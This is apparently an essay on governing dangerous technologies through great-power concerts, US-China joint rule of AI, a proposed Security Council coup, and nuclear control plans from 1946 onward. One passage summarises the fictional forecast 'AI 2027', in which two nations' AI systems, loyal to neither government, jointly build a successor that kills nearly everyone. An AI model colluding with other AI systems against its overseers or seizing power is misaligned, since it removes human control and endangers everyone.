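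The best size for the governing group depends on who can build the technology. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest AI models, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many laboratories can work with dangerous microbes, and no small group of governments controls all those laboratories.

### Scarce inputs and the power to punish

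A few governments can control a technology more easily if everyone who wants it needs something that few can supply. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on limits to nuclear exports. These limits made bombs harder to build, although Pakistan and North Korea still built them.

Advanced AI has a similar bottleneck. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines used to print the most advanced of them. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. This gives the United States considerable influence through its allies, but joint rule by the United States and China would depend on companies in places neither governs. Supply controls could become less effective as China builds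 up its own chip industry or as developers learn to do more with less computing power. They are already weak in biology, because the materials and equipment have many ordinary uses.

Great powers can also punish states that ignore their rules if they act together. The penalty of 3 that deterred A and B would also deter a third state with the same payoffs. But if one power keeps trading with that state and the penalty falls to 1, the sanctions fail, because building a banned weapon yields 4 and complying yields only 3. Müller thinks similar unity was behind the old Concert's success with smaller states, since even members with no stake in a dispute did not obstruct the pressure.

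The great powers were strong enough together to get Iran to limit its nuclear program, but a change of government in one of them was enough to wreck the agreement. International sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports by 2013, and in 2015 it accepted limits on enriching uranium in a deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. The United States left the deal in 2018 under a new president, and Iran later went well beyond the limits.

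### A modern concert of six

Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, two American foreign policy scholars, want to revive the Concert of Europe on a global scale. Its members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, chosen for their power regardless of how they govern themselves. When the two scholars made the proposal, these six accounted for about 70 per cent of the world's economy and military spending. If France's weapons count as the EU's, the six would also have about 95 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, though Britain, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would be outside the group.

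Each member would send a senior permanent representative to a headquarters in a neutral place such as Geneva or Singapore, where a small secretariat would support them. The chair would rotate every year, and leaders would meet regularly and in emergencies. Four regional organisations, including the African Union, would keep delegations there but join the members' meetings only when their regions were under discussion. Haass and Kupchan put AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction on the agenda, along with climate change and pandemics.

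Members would not vote, hold vetoes or take on binding obligations. A shorter version of the plan, the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, calls the concert "a consultative, not a decision-making body". Members would seek agreement in private and leave the UN and other organisations to carry it out. Any member could still act alone if it thought its vital interests were at stake. The others would coordinate a response and would expel a state that repeatedly threatened them.

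Stewart Patrick, then their colleague at the Council, replied in *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* that they were nostalgic for the nineteenth century. He set out his objections more fully in a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He doubts that excluded countries would accept such a body, and he thinks its supporters expect too much of a new venue. Governments that disagree in the Security Council would still disagree in Geneva, and an angry power could still block a consensus without a formal veto. He also asks how six governments would get everyone else to carry out their decisions. He would rather assemble a different group for each problem.

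Haass and Kupchan have a reasonable answer to part of this. They never promised harmony, and in reply to Popescu they wrote that they would gladly accept a concert that averted major war until 2060 and produced even limited cooperation. A permanent staff can also do what occasional summits cannot, such as circulate early warnings of an outbreak or keep officials in touch during a crisis. Patrick's question about follow-through is harder to answer. The six could enforce an export limit on something they alone supplied, but they would need other countries' police and regulators to enforce most rules.

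The war in Ukraine weakened the case for the plan more than any argument did. Haass and Kupchan had assumed that no member would be bent on conquest, and in 2021 they judged that neither Russia nor China was. Russia launched its full-scale invasion the next year. Under the plan's rules, the other members might then have expelled Russia, but that would have left one of the two largest nuclear arsenals outside the group. If they had kept it in, they would have been consulting about peace with a government waging a war of conquest. The old Concert faced the same choice in the 1850s, and two of its members went to war with Russia.

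Kupchan has since changed the design. In the Georgetown SFS interview *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he proposes a system of several concerts, with more authority passing to the regions.

All of these versions are weaker than a condominium, because their members would have no duty to obey a common rule and no joint means of enforcing one. A concert could warn a government racing to build a dangerous AI system but could not stop it. Haass and Kupchan considered and rejected something closer to a condominium, in which the United States and China would oversee world order together. They doubted that the two countries could manage their rivalry, and thought that much of the world would lie beyond their direct reach. Limited reach is a smaller problem for AI, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The rivalry is a bigger problem, because AI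 is one of the main things they are competing over.

### The United States and China as joint rulers of AI

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI until people know how to develop it safely, but existing applications could stay in use.

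The main limits apply to the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in registered, monitored facilities |

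The highest limit is about a twentieth of the computation that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The rule on chips is meant to make the other limits enforceable. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that in practice, so sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone hiding a cluster just below the registration limit could still train small models, but training a large one would be very slow.

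Because the two governments do not trust each other, the draft relies heavily on verification. Members would declare their chips and move large clusters into monitored data centres. Inspectors would check how the chips were used and track new ones from the factory onwards. Intelligence agencies could keep looking for secret sites, and whistleblowers would be protected. Better algorithms could let developers do more with the same computing power, so the draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer and allows the thresholds to change. Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, because a useful idea may take only a few pages to write down.

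Any state could join. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and could face sanctions if they pursued dangerous AI. If these measures failed, members could sabotage the work by cyberattack or, as a last resort, destroy the facilities by force. The draft comes close to joint rule by the great powers for this one technology, but it acknowledges that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

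*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a fictional forecast with two endings, both of which include a deal between the United States and China. In the ending where American developers slow down to make their systems safer, the two countries agree to a treaty and gradually replace their chips with new ones that reveal any tampering and can run only AI systems that comply with the treaty. In the other ending, the two countries' AI systems jointly design a successor that is supposed to keep the peace, but neither system is loyal to its government, and the successor eventually kills nearly everyone.

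The scenario is fictional and provides no evidence about what the two governments would do. But it raises a problem that the old Concert never had. Governments that rely on AI to negotiate or enforce their agreement need to know that the AI is working for them. A treaty that halts development before such systems exist, as the institute proposes, avoids that problem but requires stopping much earlier.

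*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first through covert cyberattacks and eventually by bombing data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This is deterrence rather than joint rule, because each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, with no common law or shared inspectors. The paper also urges states to keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and powers that coordinated on that would be closer to a concert. The institute's draft would allow sabotage too, but only to enforce limits that the members had agreed to obey themselves.

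## Joint rule first, democracy afterwards

Some writers treat the two routes as stages of a single route, in which a few governments first take control of the world and the people they rule later win a share of that control. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the general argument in his 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice*, and Tännsjö has since described how the change might happen.

### Power before legitimacy

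Nagel was writing about justice between rich and poor, not about dangerous technology. He begins with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that justice needs a sovereign, an authority strong enough to make everyone follow the same rules. The student blogger Ella (2023), in *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, quotes Nagel's conclusion that "global justice would require global sovereignty". Nagel then has to explain where a global sovereign could come from.

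He looks for the answer in the history of nation states, where, he writes, "sovereignty usually precedes legitimacy". The blog post *Paragraph to ponder* (2009) reproduces the passage. Rulers first concentrate power, and the people they rule then press for more say in how they use it, which nobody could grant before someone held that power. Some ask for reform, some attempt revolution, and some win reform because their rulers fear one.

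Nagel expects the same order of events for the world as a whole. Unjust global institutions that the most powerful states could tolerate would come first, and people could later contest the power those institutions had gathered. Joint rule by the great powers fits this description, though Nagel does not propose it.

The World Trade Organization is an example of such a contest. It opened in 1995 with a strong system for settling disputes, and by 1999 large crowds were protesting outside its meeting in Seattle. The organisation began publishing its documents sooner but gave the public no votes. The United States, its most powerful member, did far more to change it by blocking appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. The organisation's power did attract demands, as Nagel's account predicts, but the most effective one weakened the institution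 instead of making it more democratic.

Ella doubts that a revolt against a world government could succeed. The American colonists beat Britain with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands, whereas rich states would have no reason to help overthrow a global power that served them. A reader of the blog replied that the French Revolution is a closer parallel, because the French replaced their own government instead of breaking away from it. That comparison is fair, but it took France more than 80 years of republics, kings and emperors to establish a lasting elected government.

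Nagel's pattern is also a weaker guide to the future than it seems. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 regimes have taken power by force and 50 of them later became democracies. If those 50 are the only democracies, then every democracy began with a seizure of power, but a new regime that takes power by force has only a 5 per cent chance of becoming one. *Paragraph to ponder* asks whether people who want global justice should help build powerful but unjust institutions. The answer depends heavily on the real percentage, which we can't work out from the history of successful democracies.

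### Tännsjö's coup in the Security Council

Tännsjö's case concerns climate change. He once hoped to reach global democracy gradually. The UN would create a parliamentary assembly. Meanwhile, states with safe borders would give up their own defences in return for security guarantees and put some forces under the Security Council's command. Eventually the world's voters would elect the assembly directly, and it would choose a government to replace the Council.

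In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, he calls that plan "overly naïve". It might work over many centuries, but he thinks global warming leaves far less time. The lack of a world authority also makes it hard to create one, because no country wants to disarm until it is confident that the others will. He therefore reverses the order and puts the world government first.

He considers two ways a climate disaster might arrive. If it takes about 50 years and seems to have several causes, people may mistake its effects for ordinary conflicts. He gives the example of Syria, where drought drove people into overcrowded cities before the war. Rich countries would then close their borders, each government would look after its own citizens, and civilisation would eventually end. He hopes instead for a sudden event that nobody could misread, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic glaciers.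 He thinks some global authority would step in once the danger was obvious.

Tännsjö considers the candidates for that role. The Bilderberg Group, a private conference of politicians and business leaders, has neither money nor troops. The World Bank has money but no troops, and Western countries hold too many of its votes for the rest of the world to accept it. That leaves the Security Council. The idea came to him in 2018, when its members met in Sweden at the former estate of Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second secretary-general, and struck him as a group of ordinary people. He imagines them agreeing among themselves to take power, ideally with the quiet support of their governments.

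The coup requires an active popular movement for collective action against the threat. It also requires the governments on the Council to refrain from vetoing the takeover, or their representatives to refuse orders to veto it.

The movement would not need a majority. Tännsjö cites a survey in which 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians reported joining the Arab Spring protests, and he thinks the climate strikes inspired by Greta Thunberg could be a beginning. But the movement would need active support in the most influential countries, and China and Russia allow little independent protest. Egypt and Tunisia also show that a minority able to bring down a government may not be able to control the next one. Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

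Tännsjö thinks the second condition is very realistic if the first holds. In June 1950 the Council was able to call on states to help defend South Korea because the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the decision, was boycotting its meetings over who should represent China. The Soviet delegate came back in August and could then block further action. An ambassador who defied an order to veto a coup would probably have much less time than that, since governments can replace their ambassadors.

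The plan therefore depends on whether a state could back out afterwards, and Tännsjö argues that it could not. A country can break a treaty because it remains a sovereign state, but after the coup there would be no sovereign states left to leave. The new government would not allow free-riding or grant a right to secede.

This is the weakest step in his argument. He accepts that the new government might begin without its own forces and expects it to rely on powerful member states to enforce its rules. American and Chinese troops would then still take orders from Washington and Beijing, and either country could leave by ignoring the Council. The coup could end sovereignty only if it transferred control of the armed forces, which is the step that defeated his gradual plan.

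If the government survived, it would have to resettle climate refugees in habitable regions and divide the costs fairly. Tännsjö says it must restrict itself to global warming or it will soon lose public respect. He thinks it would also be unstable and would seek legitimacy by offering democracy. He argues that people will accept heavy sacrifices if they are confident that everyone else is contributing and that the burdens are fair, and he believes only global democracy can assure them of both. But strict enforcement could assure people that everyone else is contributing even without elections, so his case for democracy rests mainly on fairness.

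### What his later book changes

Tännsjö's 2023 book, *From Despotism to Democracy*, describes this sequence as "at most something we can hope for". In the Swedish edition, *Från despoti till demokrati* (2024), he explains that people can reasonably hope for revolutions but cannot plan them. Nearly all the groups that try fail, and the revolutions that succeed take everyone by surprise. He discusses three possible beginnings: a revolution, a joint coup by a few strong nations, and a contract among most of the world's states. The joint coup is the closest to joint rule by the great powers.

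The kind of crisis he hopes for has also changed. In 2019 he wanted a sudden shock and feared that a slower disaster would make countries close their borders. In the later book he sees a deep, slow and visible crisis as an opportunity. One reason, according to an abstract for a seminar by Tännsjö, is that global warming "comes with a timeline", so at some point it will be too late for political action. But a visible timeline may also persuade rich countries to protect themselves first, so this does not fully answer his earlier fear.

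The book also lists engineered pandemics and runaway AI as threats, but extending his argument to them is an inference, and a doubtful one given the timeline. His seminar abstract contrasts warming with nuclear war and terrorists spreading deadly viruses. A pathogen might leave governments only weeks to create a new world order. With AI, experts might disagree about whether a system was dangerous until it was too late to stop it.

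Tännsjö also tries to make the despotism sound less drastic. National democracies could continue to run local affairs, although they would lose control over the environment, war and global justice, and so over the dangers that justified the coup. Local dictatorships could also continue. He quotes figures from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, showing that 72 per cent of people lived under autocracies in 2022 and only 13 per cent in liberal democracies. Most people would therefore not be giving up a democratic government.

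Tännsjö now leans towards thinking that this is the only way to reach global democracy in the foreseeable future. He does not like this conclusion. In *Précis av Från despoti till demokrati* (2025), he writes that he intensely hopes critics will prove some of the book's pessimistic claims wrong.

### Goodin's slope

Tännsjö draws part of his optimism from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, whose model of global democracy needs no coup. Goodin starts his argument in *Global democracy: in the beginning* (2010) by observing that most people picture democracy in its finished form, one vote for each person, and dismiss it as unrealistic for the world. Within countries, that form arrived very late. Earlier steps limited rulers' arbitrary power and made them answer to a small group, which later grew.

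In England, for example, joint rule came before democracy. In 1215 the barons made King John accept limits on his power in Magna Carta. Parliament gained firm control over taxation in 1689, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, 713 years after Magna Carta.

Goodin calls his model a one-way slippery slope. Crises arise from time to time, and making rulers answer to more people is sometimes a way out. Once a group can hold its rulers to account, it almost never loses that power.

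The claim about losses matters more than the claim about crises. Suppose each crisis has a 20 per cent chance of adding a group to those that rulers must answer to. Ten crises would then add two groups on average, with an 89 per cent chance of adding at least one. But if each crisis is equally likely to remove a group, the average net gain is zero.

Recent history suggests that losses are common. According to the V-Dem report that Tännsjö quotes, the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen to its 1986 level by 2022. Goodin could fairly answer that rulers seldom take away the vote itself. Only 28 per cent of people lived in closed autocracies, while another 44 per cent lived under autocrats who still held elections of some kind. But the claim that the electorate rarely shrinks then holds only if it includes people whose votes cannot remove their rulers.

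Tännsjö raises a different objection, that Goodin's examples all begin with an existing state, whose subjects know which ruler they want to hold to account. The world has no such state, and the UN is an association of governments that each pursue their own interests. In Tännsjö's sequence, the despotism creates the missing political unit, and Goodin's slope can begin from there. This is a reasonable fix, but a coup would not by itself give people the common understanding of an issue that List and Koenig-Archibugi think a demos needs.

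### The Security Council's record

The Security Council's history is a partial test of the prediction. Since 1945 the Council has been able to impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it is the body Tännsjö expects to take over. If power creates pressure for accountability, the Council should have become accountable to more states over time.

The Security Council has opened up to a limited extent. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats from 6 to 10, and the change took effect on 31 August 1965, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified it within 20 months. The rival powers probably wanted the goodwill of the dozens of former colonies that had recently joined the UN.

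The reform also raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, according to the UN General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations* (1966). The five permanent members now needed four elected members to join them, rather than two.

| | UN members | Elected seats | Other members per elected seat | Permanent members with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
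| 1945 | 51 | 6 | 7.7 | 5 |
| End of 1964 | 115 | 6 | 18.3 | 5 |
| End of 1965 | 117 | 10 | 11.2 | 5 |
| 2026 | 193 | 10 | 18.8 | 5 |

Nobody has taken the four extra seats away, which fits Goodin's model. But the vetoes have not changed, and because the UN has kept growing, an ordinary member's chance of a seat is now about what it was just before the reform.

The rules for changing the Charter help to explain why. Under Article 108, in *Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly. Two-thirds of all members must then ratify it, including every permanent member of the Security Council. The UN has 193 members, so an amendment needs at least 129 ratifications. France, with less than 1 per cent of the world's people, could block an amendment that all 192 other members had ratified. Because the US Senate must approve treaties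 by a two-thirds majority, 34 senators could also block one.

Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter. Calling one takes a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and the votes of any nine Council members, so the permanent members cannot stop the others from meeting to discuss the veto. Tännsjö points to the article's third paragraph, which requires only a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council, and calls it a "nice fact" that the Assembly can vote for change in this way. But he also notes that anything the conference proposed would need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment. Any permanent member could therefore block the removal of the veto.

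Tännsjö faces a further difficulty, because if sovereign states really had ceased to exist after the coup, no independent governments would remain to ratify an amendment. The new rulers would decide for themselves whether to hand over power, and the Charter could neither compel nor prevent a handover.

### Why a ruler might agree

The vetoes are strong evidence that a transfer of power won't happen by itself. Tännsjö and Goodin can still reply that rulers sometimes give up even a veto over their own reform. Britain's House of Lords did so in 1911. It had rejected the government's budget two years earlier, and the government responded with a bill to replace the Lords' veto over most laws with a power of delay. The Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114 after learning that the king was prepared to create enough new members to outvote them.

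The Lords gave way because somebody else could override them, which no one can do to the five permanent members. Other states can still put pressure on a member that uses its veto. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later the General Assembly decided to hold a debate after every veto and invite the country responsible to explain itself. The debate cannot overturn the veto, but the new rule is the kind of step Goodin's model predicts, and it needed no amendment to the Charter.

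In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. Promises of better treatment were not enough, because the elites could break them once the danger had passed. Giving people votes made the promises harder to break.

The same reasoning shows when a world government would share power. Suppose full control is worth 100 to its rulers and shared control is worth 60, while a successful revolt would leave them with nothing. They should share if they think the chance of a successful revolt is above 40 per cent. A government with a monopoly of force might put that chance at 5 per cent, so refusing to share would be worth 95. The better it was at suppressing dangerous groups, the less reason it would have to fear a revolt.

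Tännsjö's argument relies more on rulers' need for public cooperation than on their fear of revolt. Suppose a resentful population cooperates so badly that full control is worth 50 instead of 100. Even if the chance of revolt is only 5 per cent, refusing to share control is worth 47.5, so the rulers gain by sharing. This is plausible for climate change, where billions of people may have to change how they live. It is less plausible for advanced AI, if controlling a few chip makers and data centres is enough. This inference from his argument suggests that rulers could govern AI for a long time without needing much from the public.

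Other states would do better to bargain before the great powers had secured control, while those powers still needed inspectors, supplies or ratifications from them. They could insist that the new body's authority expire unless an elected assembly renewed it. England's Parliament used a similar device after 1689. It authorized the king to discipline a standing army for only about a year at a time, so he had to keep calling Parliament if he wanted to keep his army.

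## How much power the governing body would need

People who want a world authority over nuclear weapons disagree about whether that authority should be armed. The international relations scholars Campbell Craig and Daniel Deudney both think nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist forever. Craig holds that only a world state can end the danger, while Deudney wants states to restrain one another with no ruler above them. Their disagreement matters for both global democracy and joint rule by the great powers, because either could take a strong or a weak form.

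### A monopoly of nuclear weapons

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), Craig argues for a world state with a monopoly of force, meaning sole control of the means of large-scale violence. The sociologist Max Weber made such a monopoly part of the definition of a state. Craig's world state could be weak in other ways, but it would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and stop anyone from building new ones.

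Without that monopoly, he argues, a world government could not make a nuclear power obey its laws. For example, if Russia handed over most of its warheads but hid 50, and later broke a rule, the government would have to either ignore the violation or risk the war it was meant to prevent.

Craig thinks the nuclear powers would have to create this state by compromise, and before a nuclear war, since the survivors would learn too late that it was needed. The compromise has to include governments that are not liberal democracies. If Russia and China refused to join, they would keep their arsenals, and the world government would need its own to deter them.

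According to Craig, the political theorist Hans Morgenthau told a US Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective disarmament would amount to founding a world government. But Morgenthau also thought the superpowers would not disarm until they had settled their contest for power, and that negotiation could not settle it. The alternatives were for one side to surrender or conquer the other, so he accepted muddling through. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), Craig grants that world government looks like "a total impossibility, especially lately", but he still regards it as the only complete answer.

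### Restraint without a ruler

Deudney calls his alternative "negarchy". In a review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) explains that a hierarchy keeps order through subordination, whereas a negarchy keeps order through restraints that its members place on one another. The separation of powers within a country works similarly, because a president and a legislature can block each other but neither commands the other.

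Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, gives two reasons to doubt that a world state will form. States usually grew when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbours, but nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but hard to conquer one. States also formed to meet outside threats, and the world has no outside enemy. He also fears that a world state might kill its own citizens.

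The interviewer, Luis Cabrera, summarises one of the book's proposals, under which a global agency would hold part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons and release it only when agreed conditions had been met. A president who wanted to launch in a panic would then need the agency's consent.

Shared codes delay a state that wants to use the weapons it holds, but they do not disarm it. Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991, while the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Many experts thought Ukrainian engineers could eventually have worked around the codes, because they had physical access to the weapons.

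Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), goes further. States would first take a full inventory of the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and stop producing plutonium. They would then dismantle all deployed weapons. Each member would keep the ability to rebuild some at isolated, heavily protected sites. These sites would be alike in every country and open to monitoring by the other members. He wants to lengthen the time between deciding to use a nuclear weapon and having one to use.

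More than one authority would have to approve any use, and members would write matching limits into their national constitutions. Leaders who broke the rules would face criminal courts as individuals. Any central body would have almost no armed force, and any member could withdraw. Deudney suggests that the members might occasionally set off a bomb together, with the responsible leaders sitting as close as was safe, to remind everyone why the rules exist.

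### The American plan of 1946

Governments tried to settle this question once, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the US secretary of state appointed a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson to prepare for talks at the United Nations. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the committee's five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

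The consultants began by looking for a good system of inspection and unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Most of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for nuclear power, so an inspector who found a uranium plant would learn little about its purpose. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters, and few able scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors would also fall behind the science and fail to recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, rival governments running their own plants would always suspect one another, and each would be tempted to cheat first.

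They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous operations itself, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could keep safer activities, such as most research. Inspection would be much simpler, because any uranium plant not run by the Authority would be a warning sign, whatever its owners said. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and could turn to the plants on their own soil.

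The plan depended on the physical fact that bombs could not be made on any scale without uranium, so whoever controlled uranium controlled the whole process. The consultants noted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

The United States would give up its monopoly in stages.

| Stage | What the Authority takes over | What the United States discloses |
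|---|---|---|
| UN negotiations | Nothing yet | Enough theory for others to judge the plan |
| The Authority opens | Uranium and other raw materials | Most of the remaining science |
| Industrial production | Plants that make bomb material | Industrial know-how |
| Last stage | Research on explosives | How to build a bomb |

Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year effort. The United States could go on making bombs until a later stage that the plan did not specify, and if the scheme collapsed halfway, it would still have its plants in Tennessee and Washington state. This reassured Americans but gave Moscow reason to worry, because the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners into its mines and laboratories early on, before the Americans disarmed.

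Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*, Baruch said that once controls were working, bomb-making would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the treaty, and the Authority would receive full information. He also wanted punishment for violators to be certain. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in these cases, so none of them could use it to escape punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this "unrealistic".

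Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban making and using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Under that plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone had shown that inspection worked. On 30 December the commission adopted its report based on Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

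### Why both sides refused

Craig argues that Stalin could not have accepted the plan. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and Stalin knew the Americans knew. If he signed, the Security Council could act against him at once, and he could not veto it. The United States would lose its veto too, but it could count on most of the votes, and the plan allowed it to keep its bombs for years. Soviet diplomats complained that the control agency would in effect be an American trust. Only the United States could have supplied most of the inspectors, or the troops to punish a violator.

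He also thinks the White House had already turned against real international control after learning about Soviet atomic spies, and gave Baruch the job so that Moscow would take the blame for the failure. The records of Baruch's team partly support this. In the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (August 1946), one of Baruch's deputies said the Americans had no intention of compromising on basic principles. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the world to see that Russia had been given every chance, whether or not anyone expected it to accept. But another member worried that people would think the plan had been designed to fail, which suggests he did not see it that way himself.

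Craig may also overstate how much Baruch changed the timing. The original report had already let the United States keep making bombs for an unspecified period. Baruch's important additions were the automatic punishment and the loss of the veto, which made it matter much more who controlled the Council.

Craig quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff as holding that a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating was not good enough. In the game between A and B, A had to be about 92 per cent sure of B's restraint when A stood to lose 10 if caught without the weapon. If the loss is 98 instead, about 33 times the yearly gain from mutual restraint, A has to be 99 per cent sure, and if it is any larger, even 99 per cent is not enough. A country that expected to lose its cities could reasonably have put its loss that high.

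However, this calculation assumes that an arms race is fairly safe. If A expects to lose 88 in a race because it will probably end in war, A needs to be only about 91 per cent sure of B. Craig and Deudney both think governments underestimate the danger of carrying on as they are. The status quo looked attractive to the Joint Chiefs in 1946 because they were comparing a small chance of Soviet cheating with a world in which only the United States had the bomb.

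The August meeting also shows how hard the last stage was. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. A Soviet programme that carried on in secret could have produced a bomb before the transfer was complete. Groves added that it would not be difficult to hide the production of bomb material inside some of America's larger factories.

Nobody at the meeting could say what should happen to the bombs. If the UN destroyed them all, one general warned, a country that secretly built a few would have an enormous advantage. If the UN kept some, the world would have less warning before an attack. General Charles Cabell suggested dividing the components among several powers so that no country could assemble a bomb alone, which is similar to Deudney's later idea of shared launch codes. Others objected that a great power could veto the Security Council's call for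 the parts, and that a bomb in pieces could not be used quickly, though Deudney would count that delay as an advantage.

### Would Deudney's order mean American rule?

Craig thinks Deudney's proposal would fail for the same reason as Baruch's. A regime strong enough to disarm every nuclear power would need inspectors, money and armed support, and he thinks only the United States could lead the effort to supply them. He points out that Deudney and a co-author have also called for the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision" with American leadership. Russia and China would refuse to disarm under such a regime, just as Americans would refuse to disarm under one staffed by Russian and Chinese officials. Waiting for Russia and China to become liberal democracies might take for ever. The United States could try to force them to disarm with a superior nuclear arsenal, but that would risk war and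 produce the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

Deudney's 2024 chapter does not address this charge directly, but its design offers a good answer. Baruch's Authority would have been worth capturing because it owned everything and could call on the Security Council to punish violators, whereas Deudney's union has very little at the centre to capture. Russia would keep the same kind of protected site as the United States, watch the American sites while Americans watched its own, and leave if it thought the others were cheating, so it would not have to trust an agency full of Americans.

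Inspection between equals has worked before without a world authority. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. But missiles are large and easy to count. Deudney notes that arms control between the two countries has mostly dealt with missiles and aircraft, and rarely with warheads.

Counting warheads and bomb material is much harder. The world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. If an inventory were accurate to 1 per cent, about 5 tonnes could be missing without anyone knowing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so 5 tonnes would be enough for more than 600.

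Deudney's plan can tolerate some cheating. Suppose five powers each keep ten protected sites, and one of them has secretly kept 20 bombs, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a site. A surprise attack on the other powers' 40 sites would destroy 16 on average, leaving 24 that could build bombs for a counter-attack. Rebuilding might take weeks, however, and the cheat could still threaten cities during that time. If a crisis made several members withdraw at once, each would have a strong reason to rebuild before the others.

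Craig is right that this would not end the danger, but the Joint Chiefs' standard counts against his solution too. A country that gives its last bomb to a world state must be almost certain that no rival will ever take control of that state, and it cannot rearm if it is wrong. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes Deudney's 2019 argument that states are "far more likely" to accept verified mutual cuts than to arm a central body. That seems correct. Neither writer explains why governments that recognise the danger have done so little about it, though Lewis-Jones suggests that nuclear powers have come to see deterrence as part of their identity.

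### How far the argument carries over

Craig and Deudney wrote about nuclear weapons, so applying their debate to AI and biology is an inference. The 1946 consultants' whole plan depended on uranium being scarce.

| | Bomb material | Frontier AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Nine nuclear-armed states, and others that could join them | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese | Many laboratories in many countries |
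| Visibility of the work | Production plants are large, but finished material is easy to hide | Training sites are large and use a lot of electricity, but research is easy to hide | A dangerous laboratory can look like an ordinary one |
| Scarcity of inputs | High: uranium that needs costly enrichment, or plutonium from reactors | High for advanced chips, which have very few suppliers | Low: mostly ordinary equipment and materials |
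| Ease of copying | Low: every bomb needs more material | Very high once a model exists | High: microbes multiply, and a genetic sequence is only text |

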